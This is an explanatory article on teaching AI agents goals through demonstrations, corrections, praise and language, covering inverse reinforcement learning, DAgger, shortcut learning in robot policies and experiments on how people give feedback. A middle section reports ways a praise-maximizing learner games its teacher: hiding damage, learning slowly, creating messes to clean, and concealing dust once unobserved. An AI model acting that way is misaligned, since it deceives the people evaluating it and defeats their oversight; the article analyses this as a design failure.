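# Teaching AI agents goals through demonstrations, social feedback and language, and what this means for learning human values

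## What it means for an agent to be taught its goals

An artificial agent is a program, sometimes with a robot's body, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how such agents improve by trial and error. Usually a programmer sets the agent's goal in advance by writing a rule that scores whatever happens. A person can instead teach the goal by performing the task, praising and scolding the agent, reacting with visible pleasure or annoyance, or explaining in words. The person, who knows what the agent should do, is called the teacher, and the agent is called the learner. A teaching signal is anything the teacher does that carries information about the right behaviour.

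Some of the interest in teaching agents goals comes from value learning, the project of having AI systems learn what people value instead of working from a written specification. Its success depends on inferring what a person wants from what that person did, which even a kitchen robot has to do.

### A robot, a table and some crumbs

A robot is in a kitchen where someone has left crumbs on the table. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means whether the table is dirty and whether the robot is holding a cloth. The actions are fetching the cloth, wandering about and wiping. A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, by which the robot picks an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. In this example, it gives 10 for the wipe that cleans the table and 0 for everything else.

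The robot's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with a preference for reward that comes soon. A discount factor, written γ, shrinks a reward for every step of waiting; with γ = 0.9, 10 points one step away count as 9. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of teachable agents, write it like this:

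V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward R from each action a plus the discounted value of the states s′ it may lead to, averaged over the actions according to how often the policy π picks them.

When the robot has the cloth, it wipes and gets a reward of 10, so that state has value 10. Suppose that without the cloth it is equally likely to fetch it or wander, and call the value of this state V. Fetching is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Wandering takes a step and leaves the robot still without the cloth, so it is worth 0.9 × V. This gives V = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, or about 8.2. The advantage of an action is how much more it is worth than the agent's average choice in that state, which is about +0.8 for fetching and −0.8 for wandering. A learner that shifts its policy towards actions with positive advantage will stop wandering, and V will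 rise to 9.

### Why not simply write the reward down

That calculation depends on the reward of 10. Somebody had to decide that the robot gets it when the table is clean, but the robot has no sensor for clean tables. It has a camera and perhaps some software that counts crumbs. *A social learning formalism for learners* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) starts from the problem that a programmer has to state the reward in variables the robot can sense, and what people want can rarely be stated that way. If the robot is rewarded for few visible crumbs, it can also get the reward by sweeping them onto the floor or spreading a newspaper over them. In the paper's own example, a robot with the goal of minimizing dust burns the building down. It gets a perfect score, and nothing in its design would lead it to notice that it had failed to do what people wanted.

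*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) adds cases where even a careful programmer could not specify a machine's goals in advance. A manufacturer ships one machine to many households with different preferences, and nobody can foresee every situation or task. Teaching also has a more practical motive. Najar and Chetouani present the human teacher partly as a way to speed up trial and error, which is slow and can be dangerous on real hardware.

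Before the field existed, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. In the simplest such machine, a reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur and a punishment signal would make them less likely, which is close to modern reinforcement learning. Turing taught a machine a few things, but by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

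Turing also explained why rewards and punishments could only be part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil gets at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. Picking one behaviour out of a thousand takes at least about ten yes-or-no signals, and a real task involves many such choices. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. He wanted to add "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the teacher could give orders. Rewards and punishments would teach the machine to obey the orders, and the orders would then make most of the rewards and punishments unnecessary.

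### Four kinds of signal

Researchers have since tried many channels for teaching agents goals. The names for these channels overlap badly, as Najar and Chetouani complain, but most of the channels fall into four kinds.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task or steers the robot through it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the agent to imitate, and assumes that it is optimal by the teacher's own standards. A correction is similar, but the teacher improves a flawed attempt, for instance by pushing the robot's arm into place. Current robots usually start with demonstrations. According to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone will easily get a robot to succeed about half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The company therefore adds human corrections and then the robot's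 own practice, and trains the policy with estimates of each action's advantage.

Evaluative feedback is praise, blame or a score for what the learner did. A person can give it by pressing a button, rating an attempt, or choosing between two attempts. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that run on language models, describes such choices as the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots.

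An attitude is a person's positive or negative stance towards a thing or event. It shows in the face, voice or gaze whether or not the person means to teach anything. For example, a teacher might wince as a wet cloth nears a laptop. Much of the appeal of learning from attitudes is that they take no extra effort from the teacher. Giving feedback through buttons or labels takes attention and interrupts whatever the person was doing, and *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason to look for signals that people produce anyway.

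Language can serve several of these purposes at once. Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a teacher can give before any learning starts ("keep wet things away from the laptop"), from contextual advice, which makes sense only at a particular moment ("a bit to the left"). But a learner can't always tell from the words alone how to use them. Cederborg and Oudeyer give the example of a basketball player who shouts "here". For a teammate with the ball, the shout is part of the situation, and the right response is to pass. A learner studying how to play should treat the shout as a demonstration, and shout "here" itself when it is in a good position. "Good robot" is a third kind of input, an evaluation.

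### Learning algorithms as guesses about the teacher

Cederborg and Oudeyer call all such signals information sources, meaning anything a learner can use to infer what the teacher wants it to do. Examples include pointing, tone of voice, recordings of brain activity and button presses. Buttons are the most misleading of these, because the meaning of a plus sign seems obvious, whereas a raw brain recording clearly has to be interpreted.

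Any algorithm that learns from a teacher's signals relies on an assumption about how those signals relate to what the teacher wants. A program that copies demonstrations relies on the demonstrated actions being good, and one that adds up button presses relies on the presses measuring success. The central idea of Cederborg and Oudeyer's formalism is therefore to treat a learning algorithm as an "interpretation hypothesis", which can be wrong like any other hypothesis. Cederborg's later survey gives the example of a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. The teacher may not want the robot to do the same, and certainly does not want tooth decay, so a learner that finds a more efficient way to damage teeth has misunderstood what the teacher wants.

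The test of a hypothesis is how well it predicts what the teacher does. In the simpler versions of the formalism the teacher has a utility function u, a score for every action in every state, and a fixed way Ω of turning wishes and situations into signals. The learner knows neither. After seeing a signal f, it updates its belief in each pair of guesses:

P(u, Ω | f) ∝ P(u) × P(Ω) × P(f | situation, history, u, Ω)

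The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". A pair gains credence if it was plausible beforehand and made the observed signal likely.

Suppose the kitchen robot already knows from demonstrations what a good wipe is. It wipes well, and the teacher presses the plus button hard. It wipes equally well again, and the teacher presses nothing. The teacher may be using the button to rate quality and have stopped paying attention, or may be using it to reward improvement and have seen none. Suppose these two explanations of the button start out equally likely, and that the chance of no press is 0.1 if the teacher is rating quality and 0.8 if the teacher is rewarding improvement. The probability that the teacher is rewarding improvement then rises from 0.5 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A learner built to assume that the button rates quality would instead have lowered its rating of a perfectly good wipe. The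 robot can also repeat an action on purpose to test how the teacher uses the button.

The two readings differ on the valence of silence. Valence covers whether something counts as good or bad and where the neutral point lies. A score of 3 is good from a teacher whose neutral point is 0, but bad from one who gives a 5 for passable work.

The learner can start with an imperfect interpretation because one source of information can calibrate another. If nine in ten of a teacher's evaluations are right, and the rest are wrong because something blocks the teacher's view, the learner can still work out the task with enough data. It can then identify the mistaken evaluations and learn from its camera images what a blocked view looks like. On the next task, it gives less weight to evaluations made when the teacher's view seems blocked. Cederborg and Oudeyer compare this to reconstructing an unseen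 object from many descriptions in half-understood languages, where learning more about the object helps with understanding the languages, and vice versa.

It is unclear how well this works in practice, because the exact calculations are intractable for anything like a real teacher and the algorithms that Cederborg and Oudeyer offer are sketches for others to build and test. Even with unlimited computing power, two pairs of guesses may predict exactly the same signals but recommend different behaviour, and then the learner can choose between them only by relying on its prior assumptions.

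### What counts as success

Real people don't have a score for every action, and Cederborg and Oudeyer eventually replace the utility function with the teacher's informed preferences as the standard for judging the learner. These are roughly what the teacher would want the learner to do if the teacher understood everything they consider relevant. A teacher may be pleased with a clean flat, but less pleased on learning that the cleaning kept the neighbours awake. A fact is relevant if the teacher would consider it relevant once aware of it. A teacher who only wanted the place to look presentable before guests arrived might not care about dust under the rug.

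The full definition depends on what an informed version of a person would think best for the actual, uninformed person. For example, Steve buys an expensive security robot because he expects a man called Bill to break in and wants video that will convict him. Someone does break in, masked and clearly much taller than Bill, and the robot hides. Steve, watching from home, orders it forward to film Bill's face. If Steve knew that the burglar was a stranger who would simply steal the robot, he would want it to stay hidden, so hiding is probably his informed preference despite the order. But if Steve would never learn that it wasn't Bill unless the robot moved, finding out might be worth more to him than the robot. Considering only what an informed Steve would want for himself in the same position would miss this, because he would already know.

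No instrument measures success by this standard, and the learner can never be certain of it. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept that. They argue that a precise criterion only shifts the difficulty to whether it is the right criterion, and that an agent built to maximize it has no reason to question it. That seems right, though it gives the designer a standard to reason about but no score to report. Whether a person's informed preferences amount to their values is a larger question.

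### Collecting praise, or finding out what the teacher wants

Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Satisfying the teacher is not quite the same as giving them what they wanted, and the difference shows as soon as a learner is reward-maximizing, meaning that it treats praise as a quantity to collect.

If a learner may have broken something, showing the teacher would make the next evaluation more accurate and probably lower. A learner that maximizes reward therefore does better by hiding the damage, while one that is trying to find out what the teacher wants should call the teacher over, because it needs an accurate evaluation.

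Suppose a teacher gives more praise than blame and stops once the learner has mastered the task. The learner then earns more by learning slowly. If praise exceeds blame by one point per attempt, mastering the task in five attempts earns 5 points, and dragging it out to fifty earns 50. Discounting at 0.9 per attempt narrows the gap to about 4.1 against 9.95. Cederborg adds two similar tricks. A learner can secretly make a mess to earn praise for cleaning it up, and one with a mostly critical teacher can make itself so unpleasant to deal with that the teacher gives up.

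This can happen without malice or any bug in the mathematics. To find out what the designer wanted, Cederborg proposes asking how they would react to the trick. A designer who admires it wanted a machine that collects good evaluations, while one who is dismayed wanted a machine that does what the teacher would like, but built it on a false interpretation of what pressing the button means. Experiments on how people give praise suggest that this interpretation is false, and the same concern now applies to AI systems that learn from human approval.

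The two learners sometimes behave alike. If the teacher sees everything relevant, scores absolute performance and never tires of scoring, maximizing the score is a sound way to do what the teacher wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer are willing to use reward-maximizing algorithms under those conditions, and they suggest adding a check for situations where the learner could raise its score by concealing something.

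Suppose a kitchen robot has swept the floor and could push the dust under the rug. Everything it has seen so far fits both a teacher who wants a clean home and one who wants a home that looks clean. A reward-maximizing learner would wait until the teacher had left the room, while a learner trying to find out the teacher's goal would wait until the teacher was watching, because the teacher's reaction could show which goal is right.

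## Demonstrations: copying what the teacher does or inferring what the teacher wants

Turing's pupil could get at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment, but a demonstration carries far more. When a person steers a two-armed robot through folding a shirt, the recording can include the position of every joint fifty times a second, along with the camera footage. A learner can use the recording to copy what the teacher did in each situation, or it can infer what the teacher wanted and pursue that goal by whatever means it has.

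### Copying as prediction

Behavioural cloning treats copying as a prediction problem, like labelling photos. Each moment of the demonstration becomes a training example, in which the input is what the learner could have observed and the correct output is the action the teacher took. For the kitchen robot, one example might pair an image of a crumb-covered table with a movement of the arm to the left. Training adjusts the policy to bring its predicted actions as close as possible to the teacher's. It uses no reward function and doesn't measure whether the table ends up clean.

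Unlike a photo labeller's mistakes, a robot's mistakes affect what it sees next. If the arm swings slightly too far, the next image shows a position the teacher was never in. The policy has no examples from that position, so its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step while it is on the teacher's path, and always acts wrongly once it has left that path. It will make about 0.5 wrong moves on average over 10 steps and about 37 over 100, so a task ten times as long produces about seventy times as many errors. A photo labeller with the same error rate would average 0.1 errors over 10 photos and 1 over 100. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If a copier errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters, and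 the loss at each step is at most 1, its total loss over T steps can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a human expert steer a kart around a racing-game track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller on the recordings. With the controller steering, the kart kept falling off the track. Extra laps of data made no difference, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller trained by copying an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert had always jumped from a good distance away and the recordings never showed what to do up close.

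Programs that produce text have a similar problem, because each prediction becomes an input to the next. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous letter as a clue. It got 82% of letters right when it read each letter alone, and only 83.6% when it was always given the correct previous letter during training. Training it on its own earlier guesses, including the mistakes, raised this to 85.5%.

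### Corrections on the learner's own path

That last figure comes from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner starts with ordinary behavioural cloning. It then takes the controls, and the teacher supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The learner trains again on the old and new pairs together, and the cycle repeats. With one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after fifteen. Mario got about 70% of the way through an average stage, although the teacher in that experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state.

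DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner brings about, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always get back on course within a few steps, u is small and errors no longer compound. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a plate and it breaks. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

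DAgger is also demanding for the teacher, who has to say what they would do at each moment while the learner is in control. Later systems more often let a person watch and take over when something goes wrong. Bıyık points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that such an intervention contains more information than the fact that the robot did something wrong. Some earlier methods only subtracted a fixed penalty whenever a person stepped in, which ignores how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve.

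### Inferring the reward behind a choice of path

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. To do this it needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions, or what Cederborg and Oudeyer would call an interpretation hypothesis. A common choice is

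P(path) = exp(β × R(path)) / Σ exp(β × R(path′))

Here R(path) is the total reward along a path, and the sum runs over every path the person could have taken. β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks better paths over worse ones. At β = 0 all paths are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best path approaches 1. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a path by e^β, or about 2.7 when β = 1. Bıyık uses the same exponential form, without a separate β, to model a person who watches two robot trajectories and says which is better.

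Suppose a robot watches someone cross a garden. A 5-step path leads straight through a flowerbed, and an 8-step detour leads around it. The person takes the detour. Each step costs 1 and walking through the flowerbed costs an unknown amount c, so the detour has a total reward of −8 and the short path −5 − c. With β = 1,

P(detour) = e^(−8) / (e^(−8) + e^(−5−c)) = 1 / (1 + e^(3−c))

If the person doesn't care about the flowers, c = 0 and the probability of the detour is about 0.05. The probability rises to 0.5 at c = 3 and about 0.95 at c = 6. A robot that initially assigned 50% probability to each of c = 0 and c = 6 should assign about 95% to c = 6 after seeing the detour.

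A single detour gives much less information about how large c is, because the probability of the detour is 0.95 at c = 6 and practically 1 at c = 20. But the size of c can change what the robot should do. Suppose that the next day a fallen branch lengthens the detour to 15 steps. The way through the flowerbed counts as 11 steps if c is 6, so the robot should take it, but as 25 steps if c is 20, so the robot should go around.

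Watching for longer helps somewhat. Twenty detours and no shortcuts raise the odds of c = 20 over c = 6 by a factor of about 2.6. If the person cuts through the flowerbed once in twenty trips, the best estimate is c ≈ 5.9. An occasional lapse therefore lets the robot estimate how much the flowers matter, while a demonstrator who never slips mostly gives it a lower limit.

That estimate assumes β = 1. The same record of one shortcut in twenty gives c ≈ 8.9 if the person is less consistent (β = 0.5) and c ≈ 4.5 if they are more consistent (β = 2). The data determine only the product β × (c − 3), so the robot can't learn how much the person minds without assuming how consistent they are.

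Asking can be much more efficient. If the robot offers a choice between the flowerbed and the 15-step route, a person with c = 6 will pick the flowerbed about 98% of the time, and a person with c = 20 almost never will. One answer can therefore distinguish between them, which twenty detours couldn't do. Bıyık describes methods that use demonstrations to form an initial belief about the reward, then choose the comparison whose answer should be most informative. His group's method for choosing questions needed about a tenth as much data as the alternatives at the time.

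### What the detour leaves open

Even a perfect estimate of c would rest on the assumption that the person was avoiding the flowers. They may not mind the flowers and may take the detour because they like its shade. If the shade is worth 6 points, the detour has a total reward of −2 against −5 for the short path, and its probability is again 0.95. Both explanations predict the same choices on every trip through this garden, so observing more trips can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for a garden with flowers and no shade.

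Many other reward functions fit this behavior too. The person may dislike mud, or may be avoiding the owner's disapproval. Assuming that the person never makes mistakes wouldn't show which reward function is right, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every path equally good and so fits anything the person does.

The person may also have made a mistake, perhaps because they were looking at their phone or didn't know there was a way through. Without any assumption about how competently people pursue their goals, an observer can't even tell a goal from its opposite by watching their behaviour.

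Demonstrators also differ in ability. Someone with a bad knee may be unable to step over the edging. The short path then isn't one of their options, so it drops out of the sum and the detour has probability 1 for every value of c. A robot that ignores this will infer from the detour that the person values the flowers highly.

The same difference in ability is also the best argument for inferring goals. A drone that copies the person will fly around the flowerbed unnecessarily. If it has inferred that crushing the flowers is bad, rather than that crossing that patch of ground is bad, it can fly straight over them.

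It would also help an agent to know whether the person meant to teach. Children learn from people who aren't trying to teach them, but Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that children also recognize, from gaze and exaggerated movement, when an adult is demonstrating something for them.

### Learning the wrong thing from a coincidence

In the garden, the shade and the flowers happened to both be reasons to take the same route. Agents that copy demonstrations often face such coincidences. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl and reach beside it, which works in every demonstration but fails when someone moves the bowl.

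This is usually called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, an imagined case in which two copies of a program learn to drive from the same recordings. One copy gets images of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The copy with the visible dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's braking in the recordings very well. On the road, it drives worse than the other copy and fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light only comes on after braking has begun.

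Real experiments show the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two driving policies in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's past positions as an extra input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove only about half as far as the other. It also averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, though the spread was wide. When de Haan and colleagues printed the previous action in a corner of the screen in the Atari game Pong, the copier's predictions improved but its play got worse. Measuring error on recorded demonstrations is the natural way to check a copier, but these results show that a copier with lower error can perform worse.

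Their remedy is to experiment. In the car example, someone could switch the brake light on by hand and see that the driver doesn't brake. The researchers train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, where each subset represents a guess about what the teacher responds to. To choose between the guesses, they either ask the teacher about the situations where the guesses disagree most, or let the policies act and compare their scores. This required far fewer questions to the teacher than DAgger.

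*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that this diagnosis confuses causality with a different problem. On this view, the learner comes to rely on inputs that predict the teacher's actions very well, and its own actions then affect those inputs and lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. The remedy would be to measure that shift and adjust for it directly. This explains the brake light example well, since the car's own braking switches the light on. It explains the cup and bowl example less well, because the robot is already wrong before it moves.

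Current robots often make mistakes like the one with the bowl. Many of them run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands that should, ideally, carry out the instruction. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. RT-2 was a language model that could also process images, and Google trained it to output robot actions directly.

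Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. When instructed in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a can of Coke. The two tasks came from different projects in the collection. Each project had its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the look of a scene was often enough to identify the task, and training did little to make the models rely on the instruction.

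Xing and colleagues measure how strongly irrelevant features, such as the camera angle, correlate with the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large sets of recordings that share no tasks and no angles, the measure equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the variety of tasks and angles within each set, in bits, summed over both sets. With one task and one angle per set, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle alone identifies the task. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common angles in each set, freely mixed, C is 12 and the measure drops to 0.25. The mixing is essential, since one model's success on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero when the researchers went from two camera angles to ten but gave each task its own angle.

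They also tried this on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. They trained it on one instruction filmed from one angle and another instruction filmed from a second angle, then tested it with the angles swapped. The model succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both angles, raised this to 75% and stopped the model from choosing its task by camera angle.

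*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) shows that the data are only part of the explanation. A robot had to place a cup on the left or the right as instructed. In training, the purple cup always went left with a blue towel in the background, and the green cup always went right with no towel. One model succeeded in every trial that kept these pairings, but when the instruction contradicted them, it always placed the cup according to the cup's color and the towel. A model with a different vision-language component, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, still got 47.5% of the contradictory trials right.

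In simulation, Gerigk and colleagues could predict such failures from the first camera image of each run. They checked whether the model's internal state was closer to its state for the instructed task or to its state for the task the image suggested. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setup, this measure agreed closely with how often the model went on to attempt the wrong task. The robot hadn't yet acted when the first image was taken, so the effect of its actions on its later inputs can't fully explain the failures.

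Their fix makes the image a less convenient clue to the task. During training, a small extra network is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the vision part of the model is trained to make that prediction fail. This keeps the features shifting, which makes the written instruction a more stable clue. The model that had followed the towel every time now followed the instruction in every trial where the two conflicted. Results in simulation were more mixed. π0 went from 0% to 48% success, but for its successor, π0.5, the fix worked in only two of three training runs, and success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. All the tests involved only two tasks at a time.

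### Demonstrations, corrections and practice in current robots

The most developed systems now combine copying with corrections and practice. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then adds demonstrations of a specific task, such as making espresso. The robot then practises the task. People label each attempt a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.

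A second model learns to judge how well an attempt is going. The robot loses 1 point for each step and many more if the attempt fails, so the value of a moment is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose the model predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. Those ten steps lost 10 points but raised the value by 20, which is an advantage of +10. Every action in the data then gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold. The policy learns to predict the actions given the labels, and at work the robot runs with the positive label. The robot still learns by copying, but it now copies its own better moments as well as the teacher's.

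Practice and corrections more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures, compared with the version that had only demonstrations of the task. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. For box assembly, the robot practiced in two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with expert interventions. Successes per hour dipped after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Practice can also work without corrections. In one test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with only success labels as feedback, it succeeded 97% of the time.

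Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have been enough, despite the theory behind DAgger. Taking over from a running robot disrupts what it is doing, experts don't correct consistently, and corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. In their system, corrections fix the big mistakes, and the robot improves the rest through practice.

The best way to collect corrections is still unsettled. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately creates bad situations, such as a slipping grip or a displaced object, and records how a person recovers from them. This gives far more examples of recovery than waiting for a robot to fail. A comparison of RePO-VLA with π∗0.6's learning method, using equal amounts of recovery data but leaving out π∗0.6's practice loop, didn't show that either was better overall.

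Physical Intelligence's next paper, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), trains a single model on good and poor demonstrations, failed attempts, human interventions and the practice runs of π∗0.6. Notes in the training data record how long each attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the model is asked for a fast attempt with quality 5 and no mistakes. It matched the specialized versions of π∗0.6 on their own tasks and was faster at laundry and box building. When the researchers added lower-quality laundry demonstrations, a model trained with the notes kept improving, while one trained without them could get worse.

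π0.7 can also depart from what its teachers did. The researchers had it fold shirts on a large, heavy robot that had never folded laundry. People operating the smaller robot in the training data often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger one, π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suits its arms better. It succeeded 80% of the time, against 80.6% for ten very experienced human operators who were also trying the task on that robot for the first time. It was also better than its predecessors at going against habit. Told to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the reverse of every demonstration, it often complied where they failed. Ai and colleagues still report lower success on unfamiliar tasks, at 60–80% compared with often more than 90% on familiar ones. They add that with so much data it is hard to know which tasks are really new.

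The demonstrations teach π∗0.6 how to fold a shirt, but its goal comes from the people who label the attempts and from a rule that faster is better, so none of this is inverse reinforcement learning. If a demonstrator folded carefully to protect a delicate fabric, the rule would penalize the extra time unless the labels accounted for the care.

Developers train chatbots in similar stages. They first train a language model to predict text that people have written, then usually to imitate example answers, and afterwards adjust it using people's judgements of its own answers. The imitation stages give the model most of its abilities, and the judgements shape how it uses them.

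For companies putting robots to work, the process is more of a cycle. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same routine across very different tasks, from handling garments that arrive inside out to scooping ingredients that won't stay in the scoop. Developers record demonstrations, train a model on them, test it, and then record new demonstrations that target whatever went wrong. One startup, Almond, spent four days on this and got its robot to smooth the edges of parts used to build that same robot. The routine resembles DAgger in that the teacher concentrates on the situations where the learner fails, and a person still has to decide what counts as a failure.

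## Praise and punishment: a reward to collect or a comment on behaviour

Someone who praises a robot for fetching a cloth may be giving it a reward or telling it that fetching was right. A reward-maximizing learner assumes that praise is a reward and tries to collect as much of it as it can. An action-signaling learner assumes that the teacher has some behaviour in mind and treats each piece of praise or blame as evidence about what that behaviour is.

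For a single choice, the two assumptions lead to the same result. A learner that gets a treat for pressing the left of two levers will press it again either way. The results can differ in tasks with several steps, where a learner can go back and earn the same praise again.

### A dog that never goes into the house

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They used a virtual yard of three-by-three tiles, where a dog starts at the bottom left and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should follow the path to its house without trampling the flowers.

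Suppose the teacher gives the dog 0.5 for each step forward along the path, nothing for a step back, and 1 for entering the house, which ends the day. From the last tile before the house, the dog can go in and get 1, or it can step back and forward forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 2.4, so a reward-maximizing dog stays outside. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, meaning a loop that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. The teacher can prevent this by praising only the final step or by punishing each backward step, in this example by more than about 0.26.

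In Experiment 1a, 39 participants each saw 24 different dogs take one step. They responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing, so the researchers didn't have to guess how many treats make up for a shock. Judged by these preferences, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that a reward-maximizing dog would exploit by walking in circles. The researchers also used the numerical positions on the scale to calculate the best policy for each participant's feedback, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it was a loop for 38 of the 39. One six-step loop went through the garden and still earned an average of +1.2, where treats count as +1 and a shock as −1.

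A treat seems more like a reward and "good dog" more like a comment, so mixing them on one scale might have confused people. Experiment 1b gave 40 people only physical responses, such as a rub or a tap, and another 40 only words. In the physical group, 36 people produced a loop, as did 35 in the verbal group.

Teachers might also phase out their praise as a dog learns, which would eventually remove the loops. In Experiment 2, people taught one dog, which was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback, and their praise did fall. After seven days of perfect behaviour, the loop through the garden no longer brought a reward reliably above zero. But correct steps along the path still got about 0.43, close to the value of ordinary praise, and shorter loops could still have been rewarding.

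Experiment 3 let people teach programs that actually learned from them. Each of its three versions had 180 participants and six learning programs, four reward-maximizing and two action-signaling. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the action-signaling dogs consistently went into the house. All six could learn to enter the house from a simulated teacher that rewarded only doing so and punished steps backwards or into the garden. Human teachers didn't switch to anything like that strategy when their dog started going back and forth. In the first version, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were best at exploiting it. The result was similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking mud over a white carpet.

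The action-signaling programs work by elimination. There are 2,592 ways to choose one action for each of the eight tiles outside the house, and one of the programs starts by treating each of these policies as equally likely to be the one the teacher wants. After a history h of actions aᵢ in states sᵢ, each with feedback fᵢ, its belief in a policy π* is

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × Πᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The last factor is high when the teacher praises an action that π* recommends or punishes one that it doesn't. If feedback were perfectly reliable, praise for each of the four correct steps would rule out all but 72 policies, all of which lead along the path and into the house. The prospect of more praise doesn't make the program go round again, because it isn't maximising praise.

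These results suggest that a designer who feeds praise directly to an agent as reward misreads most teachers. But they don't show that people teach exactly as the action-signaling model assumes. In Experiment 1a, the model fitted 15 people well, but another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. This second group may have been teaching the learner to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house. Participants also knew that all the learners were cartoons.

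Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had already argued in *Social is special* that feedback from people works best as information about the value of an action. They say this helps explain why psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s had limited success applying the principles of animal conditioning to raising children.

### Predicting the praise without planning to collect it

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), one of the best-known algorithms for learning from praise, falls between these two kinds of learner. It learns to predict how the teacher will respond to each action, then picks the action with the best predicted response (Knox and Stone, 2009, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*).

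*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes the procedure. At each step, if feedback has arrived, the program compares it with its prediction and corrects the prediction by part of the difference. If no feedback has arrived, the prediction stays the same. Suppose the kitchen robot predicts 0 for fetching the cloth, the teacher gives +1, and the robot corrects half of each error. Its prediction rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 after a second +1, and so on towards 1. The program has to predict feedback for an action in a situation, because predicting it from the situation alone produced no appreciable learning.

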